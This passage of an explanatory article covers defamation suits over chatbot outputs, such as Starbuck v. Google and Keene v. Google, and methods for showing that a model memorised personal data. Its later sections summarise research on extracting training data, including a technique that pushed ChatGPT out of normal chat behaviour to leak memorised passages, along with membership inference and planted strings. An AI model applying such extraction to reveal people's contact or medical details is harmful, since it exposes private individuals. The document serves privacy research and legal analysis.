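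The US Constitution limits the presumption. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a private person who has not proved actual malice can recover only for actual injury, which can include emotional distress of the kind at issue in Starbuck's suit against Google. The court made an exception for matters of private concern in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985). A credit agency had told five subscribers that a Vermont building contractor had filed for bankruptcy, when one of the contractor's former employees had. The court upheld an award of $50,000 in compensatory or presumed damages and $300,000 in punitive damages.

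That precedent fits the bookkeeper well, because her case also involves a false report about a private party that reached very few readers. It fits Wolf River less well, because Minnesota's supreme court held in *Maethner v. Someplace Safe* (2019) that private claimants must prove actual malice to recover presumed damages for statements about a matter of public concern. A state lawsuit over consumer fraud sounds like such a matter, which is probably why Wolf River's amended complaint alleges both that the statements were not of public concern and that Google acted with actual malice. If both allegations fail, Wolf River can recover only for injury it proves, and its records of lost customers become much more important.

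When a court presumes damages, the jury still decides the amount. A jury that hears no evidence of lost work may award a large sum or a token one. In some states the company can rebut the presumption, as OpenAI did in *Walters*.

### Serious harm in England

English law used to presume damage in every libel case. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a statement is not defamatory unless its publication "has caused or is likely to cause serious harm" to the claimant's reputation. A business that trades for profit has to show that this harm has caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. A company like Wolf River would therefore need evidence about its customers to have a claim in England.

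The Supreme Court explained the test in *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), in which Bruno Lachaux had sued over British news articles that reported his former wife's allegations of domestic abuse. The court held that a claimant has to prove harm as a fact, based on the statement's actual or likely effect on its readers. It rejected the Court of Appeal's view that it was enough for the words to have a tendency to cause serious harm.

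Lachaux still won, because the Supreme Court accepted the trial judge's reasoning. The judge had inferred serious harm from the gravity of the allegations, the number of readers and the likelihood that some of them knew Lachaux or would meet him later. The Court did not require readers to testify that they thought less of him.

Serious harm is harder to infer from a chatbot's output than from a newspaper article, because a newspaper has circulation figures and the output may have had only one reader. But English judges have said that serious harm does not depend only on how many people read the statement. A false claim that a bookkeeper was convicted of embezzlement could meet the test if its only reader was about to hire her.

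The Supreme Court also allowed the judge in *Lachaux* to disregard other publications that had made the same allegations. A company sued in England may therefore be unable to reduce its liability for a damaged reputation by showing that a Reddit user published the same accusation. But to recover for a particular lost contract, the claimant still has to prove that the customer left because of the output.

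## Showing what the company knew and what it could have done

The bookkeeper could prove that a false output cost her a job and still lose, because an American defamation claimant must also show that the company was at fault. If a newspaper had printed the accusation, her lawyer could ask the reporter what he knew and the editor what she checked. But nobody at the chatbot company wrote the accusation, and probably nobody there read it before the haulier did. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) describes such text as content that "feels authored, although no human wrote it".

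The plaintiff's lawyer has to look at what people at the company knew and did before the model produced the output. They may have designed the system carelessly, or even to do harm. They certainly knew that language models generate false statements. Someone may also have told them about this particular error and got no response.

### Negligence and actual malice

American judges sometimes explain negligence with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Skipping a precaution is careless if

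B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Before anyone complains, the precaution has to protect everybody, so the company can argue at length about what it would cost. After a complaint, it may only need to cover one name. Suppose a check on the bookkeeper's name would cost $5,000, and that without it there is a 40 per cent chance that another employer reads the claim within a year and she loses another $33,300. The expected loss is then about $13,300, and failing to run the check looks careless. Courts seldom do the arithmetic, but the example shows how a complaint can make negligence easier to prove.

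Actual malice depends on what the responsible people believed. Since *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), recklessness has meant that the publisher had serious doubts about the truth of the statement. Failing to check is not enough by itself to show this, and general awareness that models make mistakes will rarely be enough either. If one in ten of a system's answers about people contains a false claim, any given answer is still probably accurate. This was part of Walters's difficulty, because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this output would probably be false. A specific warning can reverse the odds, because once the company has good evidence that the bookkeeper has a clean record, it has reason to think that any output saying she was convicted is false.

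A person must also have held the belief. The law professor Eugene Volokh, writing in Reason (2025), notes that actual malice concerns the knowledge of Google the company, not of the AI. Courts go further and require the claimant to trace that knowledge to whoever was responsible for the publication. At a newspaper, that is usually a reporter or an editor. For a chatbot, it could be the engineers who trained the model, the team that handles complaints or the manager who decides which complaints to act on.

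Courts also look at what the publisher knew when it published. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court did not accept the newspaper's later refusal to retract as adequate proof of malice. But a newspaper prints an article once, while a chatbot composes a new answer for each user. A complaint can therefore show that the company had notice before the chatbot gave later answers, though not before it gave earlier ones.

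The bookkeeper learned of the claim after losing the job, so her complaint cannot show what the company knew when the haulier read the claim. As a private person she can rely on negligence, and her lawyer can ask in discovery whether other people had already reported the same kind of error. Robby Starbuck and James Keene, by contrast, are suing over outputs that appeared after they had complained.

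### Starbuck v. Google

Judge Adams's opinion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) takes Starbuck's allegations as true. They begin in December 2023, when Bard, Google's first chatbot, linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer. When asked, Bard also produced arguments for executing him.

On 13 December Starbuck posted about this on X, tagging Google, its chief executive and one of its chief scientists. A Google employee, Carla Sonnenberg, contacted him the same day. He posted again in February 2024 and tagged Jack Krawczyk, a senior director in Google's AI divisions, who then followed his account. Two days later Sonnenberg emailed him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned.

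Starbuck's lawyers wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the 22 outputs in the suit run from 14 August to 17 October, with 17 of them in August. He is not suing over Bard's outputs, although Claims Journal (2026) reported the case as one about Bard. Nine of the outputs contain accusations of sexual misconduct, four connect him with the Capitol riot, and another describes him shooting a man in the leg. According to Starbuck's *Complaint*, the names of his supposed accusers kept changing, and the articles cited as sources did not exist.

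#### Who received the outputs

Google argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the 22 outputs. Starbuck cited two people, whom he did not name. One was the woman from the mothers' group, who asked him whether the accusations by "all those women" were true. The other was a stranger who believed Starbuck had taken part in the riot because of something he had read on Google's AI. Starbuck also alleged that his children and colleagues had received false statements, and that Google's chatbot had given the number of recipients as 2,843,917.

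Adams relied heavily on that number. If it was right, people other than Starbuck had received something false about him, and she could infer that some of them had received the outputs in the suit. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe the chatbot about this and almost nothing else. Adams answered that it was at least possible that the system tracked its users and had counted correctly. The two unnamed people were also enough for the statements they had read, though Starbuck's lawyer conceded at the hearing that naming them and taking their testimony was "probably our problem" later.

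The dates in Starbuck's complaint give a reason to doubt the figure. He appears to date the conversation that produced it to 9 September, yet he also gives it as the total on 22 October, the day he sued. If the false outputs continued during those six weeks, as he alleges, a real count of recipients should have grown. Google's logs may show whether the figure is accurate.

#### What Google knew

For this motion, Starbuck agreed that he is a public figure, so he needs to prove actual malice. Adams found four allegations that could support it.

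The two letters from lawyers seem to be the most important evidence. She thought it possible that the letters identified the same accusations as the 22 outputs, that they reached the people responsible for policing the system, and that those people could have acted but did nothing. Neither side had given her the letters, so she did not know what they said. The complaint describes no specific false output between February 2024 and 14 August 2025, two days after the second letter. If the lawyers complained only about Richard Spencer, the letters would be much weaker evidence than if the lawyers complained about invented sex crimes.

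Google also argued that its legal department was the wrong recipient. Adams was not convinced, since managing an AI product is a team effort and the lawyers might be among those responsible.

Although the posts on X concerned an older product, Bard, she declined to disregard them because Google had merged Bard into Gemini and the two might share a design. The posts show that Google heard about the general problem early, but an engineer could not have predicted from a post about Spencer that a later model would invent a shooting.

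Adams also counted the fabricated sources as evidence of malice, because courts have treated fabrication that way. That reasoning works well for a reporter, who knows whether he made up an interview, but it applies poorly to a language model, whose invented articles aren't direct evidence of what any Google employee believed.

The fourth allegation was the chatbot's supposed confession.

#### The chatbot's "admission"

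On 9 September 2025, in reply to a user's prompt, Gemini's output described its false statements about Starbuck as the result of "a deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. A later output described the motive as silencing a critic of Google's censorship policies.

Google asked the court to ignore the chatbot's report of bias in its programming and to assume that someone had manipulated the chatbot into producing it. Adams refused. She reasoned that the chatbot might be able to examine its own programming and might have accurately reported a bias it found there, which would mean that Google had acted deliberately. She called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before discovery.

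*Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) uses the same word, describing the case as one in which a chatbot allegedly "rats out its maker". Volokh's point about whose knowledge counts is a serious obstacle to the theory. Even if the output were accurate, it would only be a report that somebody at Google had a plan, and Starbuck would still have to find that person.

Gemini's account of Google's conduct is probably not accurate. Experiments on models' explanations of their own answers give little reason to trust such explanations, and nothing in the complaint suggests that Gemini had access to the motives of Google's executives. Starbuck's own evidence also weakens his case for believing Gemini, because he alleges that an earlier Google chatbot gave a false account of the company's conduct. In 2023 Bard's output included a statement that Google had acknowledged the error and apologised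 to him, which he alleges Google never did.

Discovery and testing would be better ways to look for an engineered bias. Discovery could turn up the system's instructions, the rules its trainers followed and the messages of the people who wrote them. An expert could also ask the system the same neutral questions about 50 conservative and 50 liberal activists of similar prominence. If it invented crimes for both groups about equally often, it would be hard to believe that it was designed with a political bias. The complaint contains one such comparison, in which Bard produced arguments for executing Starbuck but refused to produce them for executing the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. A single pair of requests is not enough to distinguish bias from chance.

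#### Damages, and how far the ruling goes

Google argued that Tennessee law applied and that Starbuck had not shown the damage it requires. Adams held that Starbuck's fear of an attack on himself or his family was enough, so she did not have to choose between Tennessee and Delaware law. Starbuck will find it harder to prove that Google caused this fear, because he alleges that his activism draws serious threats "even without Google's defamation". The FBI is investigating several of those threats.

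Adams denied Google's motion in full, but only because Starbuck's claims were possible. She did not decide whether anyone had read the 22 outputs or whether anyone at Google knew about them. She also did not decide whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for the motion that it can.

### Keene v. Google

James Keene's complaints match the outputs he is suing over more closely. In 1997 he pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy and received a ten-year sentence. He then worked for the FBI as a prison informant against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, in exchange for a pardon, and his memoir became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*. Hall, not Keene, is serving a life sentence, so Google's AI Overviews seem to have mistaken Keene for Hall.

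The dates below are Keene's allegations, as Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) and Bot Mutiny report them.

| Date | What happened, according to Keene |
|---|---|
| From 24 May 2025 | Overviews describe him as serving life without parole, in one case for murdering three women |
| 27 and 31 May 2025 | He complains twice, and Google apologises each time |
| 27 June 2025 | Another false overview appears |
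| After 27 June 2025 | He complains a third time, and Google apologises again |
| 15 June 2026 | An overview has him serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina |
| 8 July 2026 | An overview calls him a "successful drug/gun dealer" |
| 27 and 28 September 2026 | Overviews call him a former "kingpin" and mention a weapons conspiracy |

On 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let the claim proceed on three of the four overviews from 2025. The fourth described Keene as convicted of drug trafficking. That is close to what he had admitted, which is probably why the claim did not proceed on that overview.

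Google argued that every overview carries a notice that it "may include mistakes". Keene replied that his lawyers had run test searches and found no such notice. Durkin left the dispute for later and analysed the claim as if there had been no notice. The lawyers' tests do not prove what appeared in May 2025, since Google can change the page at any time. Google's records of the page design should be better evidence. They should also show whether users had to click something before the notice appeared, as Wolf River alleges.

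Durkin also rejected the comparison with Walters. The journalist in that case had chosen to use a chatbot and had seen several warning signs, whereas someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google wants facts and has not asked for AI writing. Each overview linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false claim, but Durkin thought a reader with no reason to be suspicious would often not open it.

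Bot Mutiny reports that Keene counts as a limited public figure and must prove actual malice. In his amended complaint of 14 October 2026, he argues that Google knew about the errors for seventeen months and failed to take reasonable steps. His best evidence is the June 2026 overview, because it repeats a claim from the 2025 overviews, which he had complained about and Google had allegedly apologised for. The descriptions of him as a gun dealer and a kingpin are new. Complaints about a life sentence would not have alerted Google to these descriptions, but would have shown that its summaries of his criminal past were unreliable.

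The alleged apology would help Keene a good deal if he has it in writing. He says Google attributed the statements to an unknown error by its AI. Whoever wrote that knew the statements were false, but Keene must still show that the message reached someone who could change the overviews. Google might answer that it fixed the error in 2025 and that a later update reintroduced it, which would look more like negligence than malice. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October.

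### Starbuck's settlement with Meta

Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, about eight months after he first found its chatbot saying he was at the Capitol riot. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, then apologised publicly on X and acknowledged that the company's earlier fix had not dealt with the underlying problem. Starbuck and Meta settled in August, and he went on to advise the company on political bias in AI.

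The settlement shows that Meta preferred a deal to a lawsuit. It may have feared losing, but it may also have wanted to avoid discovery, save legal fees or improve its standing with conservatives. No judge ruled on the claim, and because the amount is undisclosed, the deal doesn't show what such a claim is worth. Kaplan's apology would have mattered more to a court, because in it a senior executive acknowledged that the company knew about a false statement, tried to correct it and failed.

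### What a company can do after a complaint

Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams found no rule that a complaint must include this. At trial, though, a claimant who accuses a company of carelessness will need to say what a careful company would have done, and none of the usual measures works perfectly.

The quickest measure the company can take is a filter that stops an answer when a particular name appears in it. OpenAI did something like this for Brian Hood. The filter affects everyone with the same name and blocks true information along with false, so a voter could not have learned from that version of ChatGPT that Hood had exposed a bribery scandal. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT also stopped at the name "David Mayer", which many people share, and OpenAI called that a mistake. A misspelling or a description such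 as "the mayor of Hepburn Shire" may get around the filter.

**Filtering a claim.** A narrower filter checks whether a draft answer links the bookkeeper to embezzlement. It usually needs a second model, because a list of forbidden words would miss "she did time for stealing from her employer". It would also have to let through "she was never convicted of embezzlement" and accurate reports about a namesake. Suppose the claim appears in 2 per cent of answers and the filter catches 95 per cent of those. The claim then gets through in 0.1 per cent of answers, and over 2,000 requests the chance that at least one person sees it is still

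1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 0.86.

A filter for embezzlement would also do nothing about an invented fraud.

If the system misread a web page, the company can stop it from using the page, or the page's owner can reword it. Either change may work within days, but blocking the page also removes its accurate information. Neither helps when no source contains the claim. Keene's Wikipedia article contained nothing to correct, so Google would have had to check the overview against the article before showing it. The Munich court thought Google could make that kind of comparison, and according to ASIS International, it reasoned that only Google can correct the algorithm.

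The company can train the model further on correct statements about the person, or edit the part of the model that seems to hold the false association. When the model itself has linked a name to a crime, this addresses the cause more directly than other fixes. It is also slower, needs testing, and can unintentionally change other answers. The model may learn to answer "Was she convicted?" correctly and still get "Why did she leave her last job?" wrong. The error may also return in the next model, so the company has to repeat the test with each release.

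None of these measures affects copies of a model outside the company's control. According to Starbuck, many of the August outputs came from Gemma, a model that Google lets anyone download. The Daily Upside (2025) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn also accused Gemma of inventing crimes about her. Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, but could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

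Companies may also respond to liability by saying less about everyone. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that AI search engines will become cautious and stop naming businesses whose identity is ambiguous. That would protect a firm from being confused with a swindler of the same name, but customers looking for the firm might no longer find it. The prediction is plausible, though no one seems to have measured this effect yet.

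### A dated notice and a second test

Law firms already advise claimants to focus on showing that the company knew about the false outputs. Benesch considers a single hallucination a hard case, and a claim stronger if the false outputs recur and the company failed to correct them after a warning. According to a summary quoted in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026), the Munich publishers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter before going to court, and Google did not respond appropriately.

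A useful letter includes the exact words of the output, the question that produced it, the date, the product, and proof that the claim is false. The bookkeeper could enclose a clean criminal record certificate. An engineer could do little with a letter that said only "Your AI is lying about me." She should send the letter to the company's registered agent and submit it through the product's reporting form, which is more likely to reach the people who can fix the error. She should keep both receipts.

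The independent tester then measures how often the accusation appears before and after the letter. Suppose it appears in 30 of 300 new conversations before the letter and in 27 of 300 three weeks later. The fall is one percentage point, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −4 to 6 points, so the company almost certainly did not eliminate the problem. That does not prove that it ignored the letter, since it may have tried a fix that failed. With the letter and the second test, her lawyer can ask in discovery who read the letter and what they did in those three weeks.

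If the accusation disappears instead, daily tests can show roughly when. If the model had been making the accusation in 10 per cent of its answers, 50 answers in a row without it would happen by chance only about once in 200 times. A sudden stop on the ninth day suggests that the company could fix the error in nine days, and so could perhaps have fixed it after an earlier complaint. The tester should also keep asking about other people whom the model has falsely described as convicted. If those errors stop on the same day, a general update is a more likely explanation than a specific fix. In the United States, the evidence rules generally bar a claimant from using a later fix to prove negligence, but she can use it to show that a fix was feasible if the company denies that.

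The hardest result to interpret is one where the embezzlement claim disappears and a claim of a fraud conviction replaces it. The company could argue that it corrected everything she reported, while she could argue that it knew its system was making up crimes about her and still let it answer questions about her. The same disagreement may decide Starbuck's case, depending on what his two letters said.

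## Showing that personal data came from a model's training

The school caretaker's case differs from the bookkeeper's because the output about him was true. He did spend two months in a psychiatric ward eleven years ago. If the parent who asked about him still has the conversation, the caretaker can use it to show that the system disclosed this, but it may not show where the system got the information.

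A person whose data a model reveals won't always need to know whether it came from the model's training. If he complains that a company revealed his medical history to a stranger, the conversation is his main evidence. The data's origin matters more if he complains that the company collected the information and trained a model on it, although lawyers disagree about whether a model contains the personal data it can reproduce. The origin also affects who could have prevented the disclosure, since a newspaper can take down an old article but only the company can change its model.

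### Four possible sources

A correct private detail in a model's output can come from text the model memorized in training, a web page the system retrieved for that answer, something the user typed then or earlier, or inference, including lucky guesses.

| Source | Test | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Save the cited pages, then ask again with search off | A retrieved page contains the detail, and the detail disappears without search |
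| The user's prompt or stored history | Read the whole conversation and any saved memories, then ask from a fresh account | The user had mentioned the detail, and a fresh account doesn't produce it |
| Inference or guessing | Change the clues in the question, and ask about invented people | The answer follows the clues, or is right about as often as a guess would be |
| Training text | Ask many times with search and memory off and no clues in the question | The same hard-to-guess detail keeps appearing |

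The parent used a search assistant, so the caretaker's lawyer should first check whether the detail came from a web page. If the product has no switch for search, an expert may be able to question the same model without it through the company's API. If the model still gives the detail, the detail is probably in the model, but the parent's answer may still have come from a page that also contained it. The company's record of the pages it retrieved would settle whether it did.

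The user's own chat history is an easily overlooked source. The parent may have typed "I heard he was in hospital once" weeks earlier and forgotten it, and an assistant that stores earlier chats could repeat the remark as if it were new information. Some companies also train on users' chats, so one person's gossip can become training text for a later model.

With search and history excluded, the lawyer still has to tell memory from inference and luck. Most of the research concerns this harder problem.

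### How a model memorizes text

*Memorization* means that a model has stored particular training text and can reproduce it. During training, the model predicts each next word of a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the actual word more probable. A model can learn from many different passages that "Paris" follows "the capital of France is", but only text containing a stranger's phone number helps it predict that number, so it must store the number to get it right. Each repetition of the number pushes the parameters in the same direction. A larger model has more parameters, so it can probably store rare passages with less interference from everything else it learns.

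*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) reports that larger versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, reproduced more of their training text, and that text repeated more often was more likely to be reproduced. One web page in the training text contained some long links a few times and others hundreds of times. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times. The medium version reproduced about half of the links tested, and the smallest reproduced none until the researchers gave it part of the link as a hint. All the repetitions were on one page, so removing duplicate pages would not have removed them.

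Size had a similar effect on personal details in newer models. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) examined 483 e-mail addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses from the training text of Pythia, a family of open models. The researchers gave each model the words that came before a detail and checked whether it then reproduced the detail exactly. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7 per cent of the details, and the model with 6.9 billion reproduced 13.6 per cent.

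A model is unlikely to have memorized the caretaker's hospital stay if one obscure page mentioned it once. Memorization is much more likely if a newspaper reported the stay and dozens of other sites copied the story.

### What researchers have recovered

*Extraction* means getting a model to reproduce memorized text. Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, picked out 1,800 that looked memorized, and confirmed with OpenAI that 604 were. Of these 604, 46 named individuals who were not in the news, and 32 contained contact details, 16 for private individuals and 16 for businesses. One sample gave a person's full name, postal address, e-mail address, phone number and fax number.

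Some of the text recovered from GPT-2 had since disappeared from its original web page, so a company can't rule out training as the source of a detail by showing that it isn't online today. GPT-2 also combined fragments from unrelated sources. One sample attributed the real murder of a woman in 2013 to a man who was a victim of a 2016 nightclub shooting. A model could attach a memorized medical history to the wrong patient in the same way.

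Three years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, did the same to ChatGPT, recovering more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text with $200 worth of queries. Of the 15,000 outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9 per cent contained details that also appeared in a nine-terabyte collection of web text. Among outputs that seemed to contain personal information, the information was real in 85.8 per cent.

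These percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers had found a way to push the model out of its normal chat behaviour. With more ordinary requests, only 0.02 per cent of ChatGPT's output was part of a long copied passage. The method that changed its behaviour did not work on any of the other commercial models they tried, and they gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

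Another of their tests is more useful in a dispute. They took 1,000 passages that ChatGPT had already reproduced, gave ChatGPT all but the end of each, and asked it to continue. It completed only 3.5 per cent of them exactly, while a sister model with less training as a chatbot completed 75 per cent. So a company that shows its chatbot failing to complete a claimant's text has proved very little about what the model memorized. If the claimant's expert extracts the caretaker's history with a special technique, that shows the model stored it, but not that any parent asking an ordinary question would have received it.

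Researchers have continued this work on open models, where they can check each result against the training text. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), 5,000 requests that named nobody extracted an average of 374 distinct e-mail addresses from GPT-J-6B. All of them appeared in the model's training text, in e-mails from the energy company Enron. The check was necessary because a model asked for an e-mail address will nearly always produce something that looks like one.

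#### Memory or pattern?

A model may also produce a correct email address without having memorized it. If a prompt contains the name Maria Keller and the model continues with maria.keller@gmail.com, it may only have followed the usual pattern of first name, dot, last name.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested whether models with up to 13 billion parameters had memorized personal data in 32 languages. They measured how much of each detail the prompt already contained. Given the text that preceded each detail, the largest model reproduced only 1.08 per cent of e-mail addresses and 0.23 per cent of phone numbers. When it got an e-mail address right, the prompt already contained a stretch covering about 90 per cent of the address on average, compared with 50 per cent when it got one wrong. When they excluded prompts that contained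 half or more of the detail, the success rate fell almost to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two.

When the models had only a person's name and similar clues, about 80 per cent of the correct e-mail addresses they produced were at common public providers, mostly Gmail, and closely followed the person's name. The models could also produce addresses that were not in their training text if the clues were strong enough.

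Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies greatly overestimated memorization of personal details. This is fairly convincing for e-mail addresses, and it may explain why Subramani and colleagues found that the largest Pythia model reproduced nearly 20 per cent of e-mail addresses but only 3 to 5 per cent of phone numbers. But a model given a strong clue may still have memorized the address, and the test can't show whether it did. Clues also can't explain the Enron addresses, because those requests contained none. An expert for the caretaker should use questions that mention neither hospitals nor illness, and should put more weight on details that nobody could work out from his name.

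### How many attempts it takes

Because a chatbot's answers vary, one failed attempt at extraction means little. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a probability. If a single attempt yields the text with probability *q*, the number of attempts needed to get it at least once with probability *p* is

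ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *q*).

The formula follows from the chance that every attempt fails, which is (1 − *q*) raised to the power of the number of attempts. For *q* = 0.001 and *p* = 0.9, it gives about 2,302 attempts.

In one example, a Pythia model had a 16.2 per cent chance of reproducing a passage. A tester would need about six attempts on average, and 14 for a 90 per cent chance of success. The older test, which always takes the most likely next word, missed this passage because the correct word was only the second most likely at one point, and the output diverged from there. The older test extracted 3.07 per cent of 10,000 Enron e-mails from the largest Pythia model, whereas unlimited attempts would have extracted about 16 per cent.

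Hundreds of thousands of attempts might also produce a passage by chance. Hayes and colleagues checked this by trying to extract 10,000 e-mails that were not in the model's training text. With 500,000 attempts per e-mail, only 0.3 per cent of them had at least a 90 per cent chance of being produced, compared with 4.4 per cent of e-mails that were in the training text. Each target was 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), which makes a chance match unlikely. Personal details are usually much shorter, so a model can more easily produce them by chance.

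An expert with access to the model's word probabilities can calculate *q* from a single run. With a public chatbot, the expert must estimate it by asking repeatedly. If the caretaker's history appears in only one answer in 1,000 and only three parents asked about him, the expert should look again at web search and the parent's own chat history as possible sources.

### Ruling out a lucky guess

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough upper limit on the chance of an accidental match, which is the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible answers. The limit assumes the answers are all about equally likely.

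Suppose an expert asks a model 100 times for a woman's phone number, and one answer is correct. If the questions gave the area code, seven digits were unknown, and they have 10 million possible combinations. The chance of an accidental match is

100 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1 in 100,000.

If the questions also gave the next three digits, only four were unknown. The chance is then

100 ÷ 10,000 = 1 in 100.

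The expert has to report every attempt, including those that worded the prompt differently, because each one was another chance to get a match by luck. A match on a common guess, such as a number ending in 1234, is weaker evidence.

The probability that a model memorized a number depends partly on how often it memorizes such numbers, so a 1 in 100 chance of an accidental match does not make memorization 99 per cent likely. Suppose a model has memorized the numbers of one person in 1,000 well enough to produce them within 100 attempts. An expert who made 100 attempts for each of 100,000 people would find about 100 memorized numbers. With four unknown digits, the expert would also find about 1,000 accidental matches, so only about one match in eleven would come from memory. With seven unknown digits, there would be only about one accidental match, and nearly every match would come from memory.

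The same reasoning applies to the caretaker, though the possibilities are harder to count. An output that he "has had mental health problems" would be true of many people. If the output named the right hospital and year, luck would be a less likely explanation. With four hospitals and 25 years to choose from, a random guess would be right once in 100 tries. A correct length of stay would make luck even less plausible. As in the bookkeeper's case, asking the same question about other people in the same job would help to show whether the question's wording is producing the answer.

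### Inferring what no document says

A model can also work out a private fact that nobody wrote down. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models the comments of real Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first answer was right about 85 per cent of the time. In one comment, the writer complained about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and the model inferred that the writer lived there.

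The model had learned about hook turns from its training text, but it did not need to have memorized anything about the user. Searching that text for the user's name and address would find nothing, and filtering out phone numbers and addresses would not prevent the inference.

Suppose the parent had pasted in some of the caretaker's posts from a local forum, in which he mentioned a medicine and a long absence from work. To test whether the model inferred a psychiatric stay from the posts, the expert can keep them and replace his name with an invented one. If the output still describes a stay, the posts are enough to explain it. If the stay appears only with his real name, that information probably came from the model or a web page. The expert should then try the name without the posts. The disclosure may hurt him just as much either way, but a claim that the company trained on his medical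 history would fit only a result that depends on his real name.

### Membership inference

*Membership inference* is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) developed it for simpler models. One of the paper's datasets contained hospital discharge records, where merely being in the data is sensitive. The test relies on the fact that models tend to assign higher probability to text they trained on. The caretaker's expert could measure the probability the model assigns to the old newspaper article about him and compare it with the probabilities for other articles.

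Zhang and colleagues argue that this can't prove anything about a commercial model, because nobody can put a limit on how often it gives a false positive, a finding that the model trained on a text when it did not. To measure that rate, an expert would need to see how otherwise identical models behave when trained without the article. An expert can't do this because the company's training text is secret and training new versions would be far too expensive.

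One substitute experts have tried is to compare the article with articles the model can't have seen because they were published after the company collected its training text. But newer articles mention newer events and may differ in style, so the model may assign them lower probability for reasons other than their absence from the training text. Choosing articles from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces these differences, but the test works only for articles from that short period, and the company may have collected its news articles much earlier than the cut-off date.

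An author could also compare the probabilities a model assigns to a published text and to unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that a higher probability for the published text doesn't prove the model was trained on it. In their imaginary example, J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model not trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because the web has many reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia entries about him. Likewise, a model could learn about the caretaker's stay from a neighbour's blog without training on the newspaper article.

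The boundary between seen and unseen text is also unclear. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that an unseen text may overlap heavily with training text, and that a paraphrase in the training data may reveal the same secret as the original without matching it. Because the test checks for a particular piece of text, it may miss the secret the caretaker cares about.

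#### How well the tests work

Researchers usually score these tests by the chance that a test ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen text the model wasn't trained on. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 tests for whether a text was in the training data of the OLMo 2 models, whose makers published all of that data. With seen and unseen texts matched for features such as vocabulary and date, the best average score was 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the texts moved scores by up to 0.42, and none of the 15 tests that work without labelled examples was robust to the change. In a lawsuit, a company's expert could fairly ask whether a high score came from training or from a poor choice of comparison texts.

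Stronger tests involve training extra models for comparison. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) used this method on models of up to 1 billion parameters. The test worked better than chance, but its score stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. On texts containing personal information, the eight tests that Luo and colleagues tried mostly scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

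Zhang and colleagues seem right that a membership score should not be enough to prove a case by itself. It may still help an expert choose which passages to try to extract from the model.

### Planted strings

Extracting long, unpredictable text from a model avoids the problem with false positives, because a model that wasn't trained on the text would almost never produce it. Zhang and colleagues also recommend planting random strings in a document before publishing it.

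Suppose a patients' charity adds a random nine-digit code to the hidden part of each of its web pages. There are a billion possible codes. If a model never trained on the page, it has no reason to prefer the real code, so the code's rank among all the alternatives is a matter of luck. The chance of a false positive is at most

*k* ÷ *N*,

where *N* is the number of possible codes and *k* is the lowest rank that the expert will accept as proof. In practice, the expert can compare the real code with 999 others drawn at random. If the model finds the real one the most probable of the 1,000, the chance of that happening by accident is at most 1 in 1,000.

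The charity has to choose the code randomly and keep proof of when it did so. The code must also be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere. Watermarking, a related method, uses a secret random key to slightly shift the word choices throughout a text.

*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports that in one configuration, the evidence from planted text was 73 times as likely if a model had trained on the page as if it had not. A judge who had put the chance of training at 10 per cent would then raise it to about 89 per cent. But the 73 to 1 ratio comes from simulated trials, so it is a forecast of how the method might perform, not a measured error rate.

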